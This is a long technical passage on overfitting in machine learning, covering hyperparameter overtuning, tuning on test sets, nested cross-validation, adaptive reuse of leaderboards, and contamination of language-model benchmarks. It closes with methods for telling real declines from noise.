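Meta-overfitting is the gap between the validation error and test error of the currently selected configuration. Overtuning compares that configuration's test error with the lowest test error among the current and earlier incumbents, the earlier ones being configurations the team would have kept if it had stopped sooner. Test regret compares it with the lowest test error among all configurations tried, including those that never led on validation error, so it is at least as large as overtuning.

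An invented search with four steps shows how the three can differ.

| Step | Validation error | True error | Incumbent after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 33% | Step 1 |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | Step 2 |
| 3 | 27% | 28% | Step 2 |
| 4 | 22% | 29% | Step 4 |

The incumbent's gap grows from 3 points to 4 and then 7, so meta-overfitting more than doubles. But the incumbents' true errors are 33%, 30% and 29%, so each new incumbent improves on the last and overtuning is zero. Test regret is 1 point because the configuration at step 3 has the lowest true error but never becomes the incumbent. Its validation error is 1 point too low, while that of the configuration at step 2 is 4 points too low.

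Now suppose the configuration at step 4 had a validation error of 25% and a true error of 31%. The gap between them would be 6 points, smaller than before, but the search would have replaced a model whose true error was 30% with a worse one. Overtuning would be 1 point and test regret would be 3 points.

Overtuning requires the gap between validation and true error to vary across configurations. If the new incumbent has a lower validation error than an earlier one but a higher true error, its gap must be larger. A gap that is the same for every configuration can't cause a wrong choice, however large it is. Schneider and colleagues therefore consider meta-overfitting a side issue in tuning, where validation scores serve mainly to rank configurations.

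To compare overtuning across problems, they divide it by the largest improvement in true error that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. In the altered search, true error fell by as much as 3 points, from 33% to 30%, but the final configuration's was 31%, so relative overtuning is 1/3, or 0.33. A value of 1 means that the final configuration is no better than the first, and a value above 1 means that it is worse.

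Low overtuning doesn't identify a good tuning method. A team that tries only one configuration can't overtune, by definition. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one such team ends with a true error of 35%, while another tries ten configurations, reaches 20% along the way and ends at 22%. The second team has overtuned by 2 percentage points but has a much better model.

### How often a search ends with a worse model

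Schneider and colleagues applied these measures to published records from seven large tuning studies, which used random search or a fixed grid of configurations. They first excluded the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent beat the first configuration's test performance by at least 0.001, where accuracy is measured from 0 to 1. Dividing by such a small improvement would give meaningless ratios. Among the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning and another 10% lost less than a tenth of the gain. About 10% had relative overtuning above 1.

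That last group makes up about 6% of all runs. The true frequency of harmful searches could be higher, because the exclusion also removes runs in which the first configuration was the best incumbent and the search then moved to a worse one. Noise in the test scores creates a smaller bias in the other direction. Test errors are also estimates, and overtuning can't be negative, so the noise makes some harmless searches look slightly overtuned.

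The amount of overtuning differed widely across the seven studies. One study, of 62,208 configurations of small neural networks on four regression datasets, had almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began. The number of configurations therefore can't be the main cause.

Schneider and colleagues used one of those two studies to estimate the effects of several factors, which it had varied systematically. The study ran 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten two-class problems. The table converts their regression coefficients into multipliers. The baseline is an elastic net (a linear model with penalties on its weights), tuned for accuracy on 500 cases with a single 80/20 split into training and validation data.

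| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cases | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Tuned for cross-entropy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Tuned for ROC AUC | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
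| CatBoost (boosted trees) | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and better resampling have the effects expected from the arithmetic of the 100 models, since both reduce the noise in each score. The choice of metric has a less consistent effect. Compared with accuracy, ROC AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) made overtuning more common but somewhat smaller, and cross-entropy made it slightly more common but much smaller. In several of the other studies, searches guided by accuracy overtuned more than those guided by cross-entropy.

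The large multipliers for boosted trees may not apply elsewhere. In two of the other studies, boosted trees were among the more robust methods and neural networks overtuned more. The elastic net's figures may be low because its candidates are similar, since changing the penalty on a linear model often changes few predictions. Schneider and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their regression left out interactions, such as whether more data helps some model families more than others.

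Longer searches were more likely to overtune. According to the fitted curve, the odds roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations and changed little over the next 250.

### Tuning directly on the test set

Textbooks forbid choosing hyperparameters on the test set, because picking the highest test score inflates the reported result. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) measured this effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight network architectures on each of five benchmarks, giving 40 architecture–benchmark pairs. For each pair they divided the data randomly 30 times, and for each division they trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, or 36,000 models in all.

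They picked one model from each group of 30 by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the test accuracy of the two picks. The difference is the advantage of tuning on the test set. It can't be negative, because the second pick has the highest test accuracy in the group by definition.

| Benchmark | Test cases per division | Average inflation, by architecture | Change in the ranking of architectures |
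|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | None |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | One adjacent pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | One adjacent pair |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | None |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | None |

Inflation appeared in all 40 pairs, but in 35 it was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's accuracy across data splits. The top architecture was the same on every benchmark, and the two pairs that swapped places were too close to rank reliably under either rule.

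The number of test cases accounts for much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and RTE. If the 30 models had been equally good and their errors independent, the inflation would have been about 0.5 points for a typical CIFAR-10 network and 4.5 for DistilBERT, whose measured inflation on RTE was 2.81. The measured values are lower partly because some configurations were better than others. On CIFAR-10, the two rules chose the same configuration in almost half of the runs, so seeing the test data gave no advantage in those runs.

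Fregonara and colleagues also scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 independent images, the replication set that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. This suggests that the test-tuned models had scored higher on the original test set because of luck rather than quality.

The rankings were stable only when every architecture was tuned on the test set. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook a rival that they would otherwise have trailed. All the architectures also had the same budget of 30 configurations. If one team tried 30 configurations and another 3,000, their scores would be inflated by different amounts, and the ranking could favour the team that tried more.

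The stable rankings are also averages over 30 divisions of the data, while many papers report results from only one. Within a single division, tuning everything on the test set reversed an average of 1 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures, depending on the benchmark. Even without tuning on the test set, rankings from two separate divisions disagreed on more pairs, 2.5 to 7.2, so a ranking from a single division is unreliable.

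### Why the two studies are compatible

Schneider and colleagues warn that tuning can undo its own gains, while Fregonara and colleagues find that even improper tuning does little harm to rankings. These results concern different comparisons. Overtuning concerns configurations of one kind of model, where the best candidates may differ by a fraction of a point and noise can easily reverse their order. Fregonara and colleagues ranked architectures, and the best and worst on each benchmark differed by 3 to 15 points. A search can choose the wrong learning rate for two architectures and still rank them correctly.

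Relative overtuning also makes small losses look large. If tuning improves accuracy by 0.2 points and then loses that gain, the run's overtuning counts as severe, although few users would notice the difference.

The studies roughly agree where they measured the same thing. The inflation that Fregonara and colleagues report is the test regret defined above, measured on a finite set of test cases. It is the best test score among the 30 models minus the test score of the model selected on validation data. On RTE it was 1.3 to 2.8 points. In the regression by Schneider and colleagues, searches that optimised accuracy on 500 cases with a single split had an average final regret of about 1.1 points for the elastic net and 2.3 for the neural network. In both studies, regret fell steeply with more data.

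Random search chooses configurations without looking at earlier scores, so it leaves open whether methods that use those scores widen the gap between validation and test scores. An engineer who studies each result before choosing the next experiment can follow a lucky score to similar configurations that benefit from the same accident. Bayesian optimisation automates this by fitting a model to past scores and trying configurations that the model predicts will do well. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such methods could produce larger gaps.

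Schneider and colleagues provide partial evidence on this point from searches of 250 configurations tuned for ROC AUC. Two Bayesian methods overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. One also had lower test regret than random search, and the other had about the same. Adaptive search may therefore inflate validation scores more and still choose better configurations, because its fitted model averages over the noise in neighbouring scores. Neither study tested people who change the features, architecture and code after each disappointing result, or many teams sharing one test set.

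### Correcting the reported score

The simplest correction is to score the selected model once on a test set that played no part in the search. Setting those cases aside leaves less data for training and tuning.

Cross-validation uses scarce data more fully than a single split. In the five-fold version, an analyst divides the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. The average score has less variance than a score from a single split of the same proportions. For a fixed configuration, it slightly underestimates the performance expected from training on all the data, because each model trains on only 80% of it. But if the analyst compares 100 configurations this way and picks the one with the best average, the selection still biases that average upward, because it favours configurations whose scores were raised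 by chance.

Nested cross-validation runs the whole search inside an outer cross-validation loop. The analyst sets aside one part of the data, runs a complete cross-validated search on the rest, and scores the chosen model on the part set aside. The analyst repeats this for every part and averages the scores. Each model is scored on data that had no influence on its selection, so picking the winner doesn't inflate its score. The average estimates the performance of the tuning procedure rather than of one configuration, since each round may choose different hyperparameters.

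With 100 configurations and five parts at both levels, the inner searches of nested cross-validation need 2,500 model fits, compared with 500 for ordinary cross-validation. The analyst must then search once more on all the data to get a model to use. Cory-Wright and Gómez note that nesting used in this way improves the estimate but does not change the choice of hyperparameters.

Either kind of cross-validation fails if part of the pipeline has already been fitted using the cases used for scoring. Sauer and colleagues describe the common shortcut of preparing the full dataset first, for instance by filling in missing values with the overall average, and then cross-validating only the learning algorithm. The analyst has to repeat every step that estimates something from the data, including feature selection, within each round.

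### Making a better choice

Repeating cross-validation with several random partitions and averaging the results reduces the noise from how the data were divided, but it can't remove the noise from having a small dataset. Cory-Wright and Gómez compared repeated cross-validation with two alternatives on 13 real datasets, using sparse regression (which limits the number of variables) and decision trees. Changes in test error are averages relative to ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and negative values are improvements.

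| Method | Test error, sparse regression | Test error, decision trees | Typical time, regression / trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | – | – | 35 s / 0.16 s |
| The same, with 20 partitions | −3.1% | +2.7% | 763 s / 3.3 s |
| Stability penalty | −5.6% | −6.8% | 611 s / 6.8 s |
| One-standard-error rule | +4.6% | +9.7% | Almost no extra time |

The stability penalty is their own proposal. For each configuration they remove one part of the data, refit the model, and record how much the loss on each case changes. The instability $\mu(c)$ is the average absolute change for the part whose removal matters most. They then choose the configuration that minimises

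$$V(c) + w\,\mu(c),$$

and use an outer cross-validation loop to choose the weight $w$. A weight of zero gives ordinary cross-validation, so the method can fall back on standard practice. Because of the outer loop, it also produces a fairer estimate. For decision trees, the ordinary cross-validation error of the winner was 10.3% below its test error, while the nested estimate was 0.2% above.

The penalty doesn't always help. In a theoretical analysis of ridge regression, Cory-Wright and Gómez show that the penalty lowers test error when the data are noisy relative to the signal and raises it when the signal is strong. In simulations, the gains reached about 6% and the losses about 2%. Results on some real datasets also differed in direction from the average. On one with 25 cases, the penalised decision trees had a test error of 1.60, compared with 1.20 for ordinary cross-validation.

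Reshuffling draws a new split for each configuration instead of using one split for the whole search, and it requires no extra model fits. In searches for ROC AUC with a single split per configuration, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling cut both the odds and the size of overtuning by about a quarter and reduced test regret by 0.006. Meta-overfitting rose by 0.055, because scores from different splits are less correlated and the best score is therefore more inflated. But a split that happens to make a poor region of the search space look good no longer affects every configuration in that region. Averaged over all metrics and resampling methods, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning, so these results support it only for some kinds of search.

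Cautious rules don't simply choose the configuration with the best validation score. The one-standard-error rule takes the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. In the comparison above, it gave worse predictions and less stable choices than ordinary cross-validation. An older proposal by Andrew Ng picks a configuration at a chosen percentile of the validation scores rather than the best one. It helped on noisy synthetic data but could be too conservative when there was less noise.

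Some teams reserve a separate set of cases for the final choice among the leading configurations. Schneider and colleagues report that, in a study of 118 datasets, this made the chosen models worse because it left less data for the search. They also tested a rule that stops Bayesian optimisation once the likely further improvement is smaller than the noise in the cross-validation score. The rule reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter in searches with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild. It saves computation but can end a search before it finds a truly better configuration.

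## Repeated use of public test sets

Thousands of researchers can use the same public benchmark for years, and each can see how earlier models scored before designing the next one. This is called *adaptive reuse*. It differs from choosing between finished models because the scores influence how later models are designed, as well as which model is selected. A new model may therefore depend on the test cases before anyone scores it. The guarantee for a model fixed in advance then no longer applies, even if nobody has seen the test answers.

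The finite-class bound given earlier puts the largest error among the scores of $k$ models fixed in advance at order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ on $n$ test cases. With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, that is 2.6 percentage points, leaving out constants. A researcher who chooses each model after seeing the earlier scores also submits only $k$ models, but different scores would have led to different models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that each score can take $n+1$ values, so a fixed strategy could lead to as many as $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models. A bound has to cover all of them, and the logarithm of their number is about $k \log n$ instead of $\log k$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the worst-case error is therefore of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 32 points in the same example.

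### Overfitting from scores alone

A simple attack comes close to this worst case. Suppose the labels of 10,000 test cases are fair coin tosses, so no model can truly beat 50%. An attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the best of them averages 51.6%, which is ordinary selection bias. The attacker then reverses every list that scored below 50%. All the lists now do slightly better than chance on these particular cases, by 0.4 points on average. For the final submission, the attacker takes a majority vote of the lists on each case, which has an expected score of

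$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right) \approx 60\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. On new cases the vote would still be right 50% of the time. Only the last submission used any feedback, so a single adaptive step caused most of the inflation.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran an attack of this kind against the scoring rule used by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard's accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased.

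The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for each new decision, but dividing 10,000 cases among 1,000 models would leave ten for each. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the scores instead. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can affect the answers. If the answers reveal little about individual cases, nobody can use them to fit those cases. In the coin example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score would cut the true test accuracy of the majority vote from 60% to about 52.4%. The noise would also put every honest entrant's score off by about 2 points.

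### New test sets and old competitions

Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting. Larger studies published in 2019 found much less of it.

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and found that accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones. The newest models lost the least. They should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, because their designers had seen the most scores. A model built on random features, an approach older than today's networks, fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Across all the models, each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. On ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies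 almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images they had collected, which supports their explanation that the new test set was harder.

The rankings were less reliable for models with nearly equal scores. The ImageNet models that had ranked first and fourth, at 82.9% and 82.5%, both scored 72.2% on the new images. The new test sets have a sampling error of about one percentage point, which could hide a small amount of adaptation.

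Kaggle competitions allow a more direct check because Kaggle divides each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see, and a private part that decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers 120 competitions, 34 of which used accuracy as the measure. The public and private scores agreed closely overall in all but one of those 34. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that its public and private parts were not comparable random samples.

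Among the top 10% of submissions, the two scores typically differed by about a point or less. The differences were bigger in a competition with only 90 public test cases and in one whose roughly 4,000 cases came from seven people. Statistically significant differences were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so entrants probably adapted to the public cases a little.

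Scores on public test sets were inflated far less than the worst case allows. One speech-recognition competition received $k = 24{,}263$ submissions and had $n = 3{,}171$ public test cases. Because $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 2.8, well above 1, the worst-case theory put no limit on the inflation, but the top submissions tended to do slightly better on the private test cases than on the public ones.

### Why the worst case did not appear

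One explanation is that benchmark models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. The figure would be 62% if their mistakes were independent. By the correlation formula given earlier for tuning, this similarity reduces the inflation of the best score by a little over a third.

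Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models a test set of 50,000 images can support if every score must be within one percentage point of the true accuracy, with 95% probability. The standard bound gives about 257,000 models, and accounting for similarity between models multiplies this by four. Both figures assume that the models are fixed in advance. Under adaptive reuse, the similarity must hold for all the models that researchers might have submitted if earlier scores had been different, which is much harder to check.

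A large number of classes also makes overfitting harder. A random guess among 1,000 classes is rarely right, so its score gives little information about the labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with $m$ classes and no prior knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed to inflate the score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $m$. A real attacker, however, can get prior knowledge from a good model. Their best attack on ImageNet considered only an existing model's two most likely classes for each image, which almost turned the task into a two-class problem. With 5,000 submissions, it raised the score by about 3 points. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do anything similar by accident. This explanation doesn't apply to benchmarks with only two classes.

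A third explanation is that researchers mostly pay attention to clear improvements on the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder makes this a rule for leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point, an entrant can set at most about 100 records, so far fewer sequences of scores are possible, and those sequences can lead to far fewer models.

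In the coin example, the first random list would score near 50%. About 2% of lists would score above 51%, and the first of these would become the new record. The next record would require about 52%, four standard deviations above chance. The attacker would therefore learn the scores of two or three lists instead of a thousand.

The table compares how the error grows with the number of submissions for 10,000 test cases. The formulas leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so the growth along each row is more informative than the exact values.

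| Models and published scores | Order of the error | 1,000 submissions | 1 million submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Adaptive, exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 32 points | No useful limit |
| Adaptive, noise added to scores | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ | 5.6 points | 32 points |
| Adaptive, Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 12 points | 13 points |

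The Ladder's guarantee is narrower than the others because it covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score. On submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own rule. It is weaker against an entrant with several accounts, each of which gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

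Most benchmarks publish exact scores, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond mainly to convincing records behave as if the Ladder were in place. This could explain the ImageNet and Kaggle results, though neither study tested it directly.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

Modern language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for reasoning, coding, translation and other tasks, and users weight these differently. Allouah and Duchi argued in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026) that this weakens the protection against overfitting that comes from paying attention only to record scores.

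They give an example with two tasks. Three models, submitted in turn, have these losses:

| Model | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The third model sets no record on a leaderboard that shows only the average, and its developers learn nothing more. But it is by far the best model for a user who cares only about task 2. A leaderboard that serves users with any weighting of the tasks therefore has to reveal something about all three models. With more tasks, many successive submissions can each be the best under some weighting, and each one reveals more about the test cases.

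Their main theorem gives the number of test cases needed to track the best score under every weighting, to a fixed accuracy, over $k$ submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, this number grows like $\log k$, as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times $\log k$, it grows like $\sqrt k$, as it does for arbitrary adaptive questions. Between these two cases, it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a million submissions, $\log k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt k$ is 1,000.

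This $\sqrt k$ refers to the number of test cases needed under the best possible scoring rule, which may add noise. With exact scores, the test set would have to grow like $k$ to keep the error $\sqrt{k/n}$ fixed. The $\sqrt k$ requirement remains even if the leaderboard reveals only the name of an approximately best model.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They picked two existing models with complementary strengths and generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one model or the other. They submitted all the rules, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final submission.

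They compared two kinds of feedback. "Records only" published a new overall score only when a submission beat all earlier ones. "Task profiles" published a submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. A false winner is a final submission that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials.

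| Benchmark | Submissions | Score gap, records only | Score gap, task profiles | False winners, records only | False winners, task profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

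The final submission never ranked first on the held-out questions. Publishing only records, with no minimum step, also gave poor protection on three of the four benchmarks. On HELM Capabilities, adding a minimum step of half a point reduced the share of false winners from 56% to 8% for records only, and from 93% to 67% for task profiles. A larger step blocks more false progress but also hides real improvements.

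These submissions were constructed, and nobody develops language models by submitting thousands of random rules. The largest budget is close to the 35,247 submissions in the busiest of the Kaggle accuracy competitions, but those came from many entrants who were trying to build good models. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Their results do show that reassuring evidence from benchmarks with one main score, such as ImageNet, may not apply to benchmarks with many.

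### Three ways to inflate a benchmark score

Developers can overfit to a test set by repeatedly using its scores to choose between models, even if they never see the test cases. A benchmark score can also rise because developers optimise for the benchmark's particular features, or because the test cases enter the training data.

| Cause | What influences the model | Does a secret test set prevent it? |
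|---|---|---|
| Adaptive reuse | Scores of earlier models | No |
| Benchmark-specific optimisation | The benchmark's format, style or construction | Only partly |
| Contamination | Test cases or their answers | Yes, if it was always secret |

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes two problems with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its creators gave the training and test sets different distributions of answers so that models couldn't succeed by repeating the most common training answer. But for many types of question, the test distribution was roughly the inverse of the training distribution, and many published methods exploited this, for example by answering mostly "yes" where the usual training answer was "no". The benchmark also had no official validation set, so most teams chose their models on the test set. On some question types, a program that guessed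 at random from the inverted distribution beat the best published methods without looking at the images.

### Test questions in the training data of base models

Qin, Xie and colleagues (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, November 2026) looked for contamination in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, often in the original order. One reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble".

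Qin and colleagues counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer without being given any of them in its input. By this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 74% of HumanEval. The other two models leaked less than 10% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

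They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The evidence of contamination is strong, since a model is very unlikely to produce dozens of exact test questions in the right order by chance. The adjusted averages are harder to interpret. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, but the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them, so the adjusted score is too low.

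The adjustment removes too little elsewhere, because a model can benefit from training on test items that it doesn't recite. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HemanEval, with more tests and its own reference solutions. Under the strict rule, only 6% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE, although most of the problems were evidently in the model's training data. The adjusted average may therefore be higher or lower than what a clean model would have scored.

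The WinoGrande benchmark also produced misleading matches. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models matched 13% to 14% of WinoGrande's test items. If the averages include these matches and weight all benchmarks equally, the matches account for at most 0.7 points of each model's drop and hardly affect the ranking.

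### Modified coding tasks and hidden rules

Coding agents also do worse on altered versions of familiar tasks. DeepSWE, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, measures how well agents add features to software. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. One small change requires lowercase filenames. When Qin and colleagues ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

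The models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the modified tasks may simply be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, and a rewritten test may reject good solutions. Recht and colleagues attributed drops of similar size on ImageNet to harder images. The two coding models also lost similar amounts, as they would if the changes had made the tasks harder for everyone. With only 89 tasks, sampling error could account for a few points as well. It would help to know how much longer people take on the modified tasks, or how much the score of a model trained before DeepSWE existed would drop.

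The evidence that some models can reproduce hidden test rules is more specific. Terminal-Bench grades agents with tests the agents cannot see. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported in November 2026 that in 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules found only in those tests, while its predecessor never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the old one. If the edit had only made the task harder, that would not explain this behaviour.

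In a replication by Qin and colleagues, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. They separately asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a task about writing four-part harmony. It listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which the task doesn't mention. Any single case is weaker evidence than the pattern, because a model might guess conventional vocal ranges and an automatic judge counted the cases.

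### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check their fixes. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier one. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

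The first is that many tests reject correct solutions, which is misspecification rather than overfitting. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not given in the task, and others checked for features that the task didn't include.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

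The two problems make each other worse. About 82 of the 500 tasks had serious faults, so a model without inside information would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can raise its score by using memorised details that the tests require but the task descriptions omit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required and roughly which software release had introduced it.

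OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which its checks had found less contamination. On the public part of that benchmark, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, which could lower scores, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, which could raise them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

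## How overfitting is detected

Nobody can measure population risk directly, so every check for overfitting compares one score with another. A gap between the scores can come from overfitting, but also from sampling noise, different populations, or different ways of computing the scores. Each check covers only some of the steps between training loss and what users want, so a model can pass several checks and still not meet users' needs.

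### Training and validation curves

Engineers usually start by plotting training and validation loss after every epoch. If validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling, training loss is probably no longer a good guide to performance on new cases.

The training and validation curves are comparable only if the engineer computes them in the same way. Many programs record training accuracy on augmented images, which are often harder than the clean images in the validation set. This lowers the training curve and hides part of the gap. For this reason, *Residual-Calibrated Multimodal Spatiotemporal Learning for Future Beam Prediction* (2026), a paper on choosing radio beams, warns against comparing its own training and validation accuracies directly. Scoring the training examples again, without augmentation and with the weights fixed, solves the problem.

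A smooth validation curve can look more precise than it is. Engineers score the same cases at every epoch, so if those cases are unusually easy, every point on the curve is too high. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to fixed questions, from data noise, the variation from drawing different sets of questions. The fluctuations in a validation curve reflect only prediction noise.

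Curves also miss any fault that the training and validation data share, such as near-copies of the same case in both sets.

### Telling a decline from noise

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 84% accuracy on 500 cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either way. A one-point drop is only five cases and falls within that margin. The margin is much wider for smaller sets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts it at about 16 points for 36 questions when accuracy is near one half. It recommends using such a small set only to see whether anything is happening, never to choose a checkpoint.

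Comparing two checkpoints on the same cases gives a sharper answer, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of cases that only the earlier checkpoint gets right, and $c$ the number that only the later one gets right. Accuracy changes by $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The table applies this to two possible declines from 84% on 500 cases. The unpaired column gives the standard error when the checkpoints are scored on separate sets of 500 cases.

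| Only earlier right | Only later right | Change in accuracy | Standard error, paired | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | −1 point | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5 | −3 points | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The one-point drop could easily be chance in either a paired or an unpaired analysis. The three-point drop is three paired standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference, but it would not count as significant in an unpaired analysis.

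Pairing helps less when the models are less alike. Wang found that for two different language models, the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which would be 1.6 points here. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared prompting methods on 150 shared questions and had paired standard errors of 1.3 to 3.2 points, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points.

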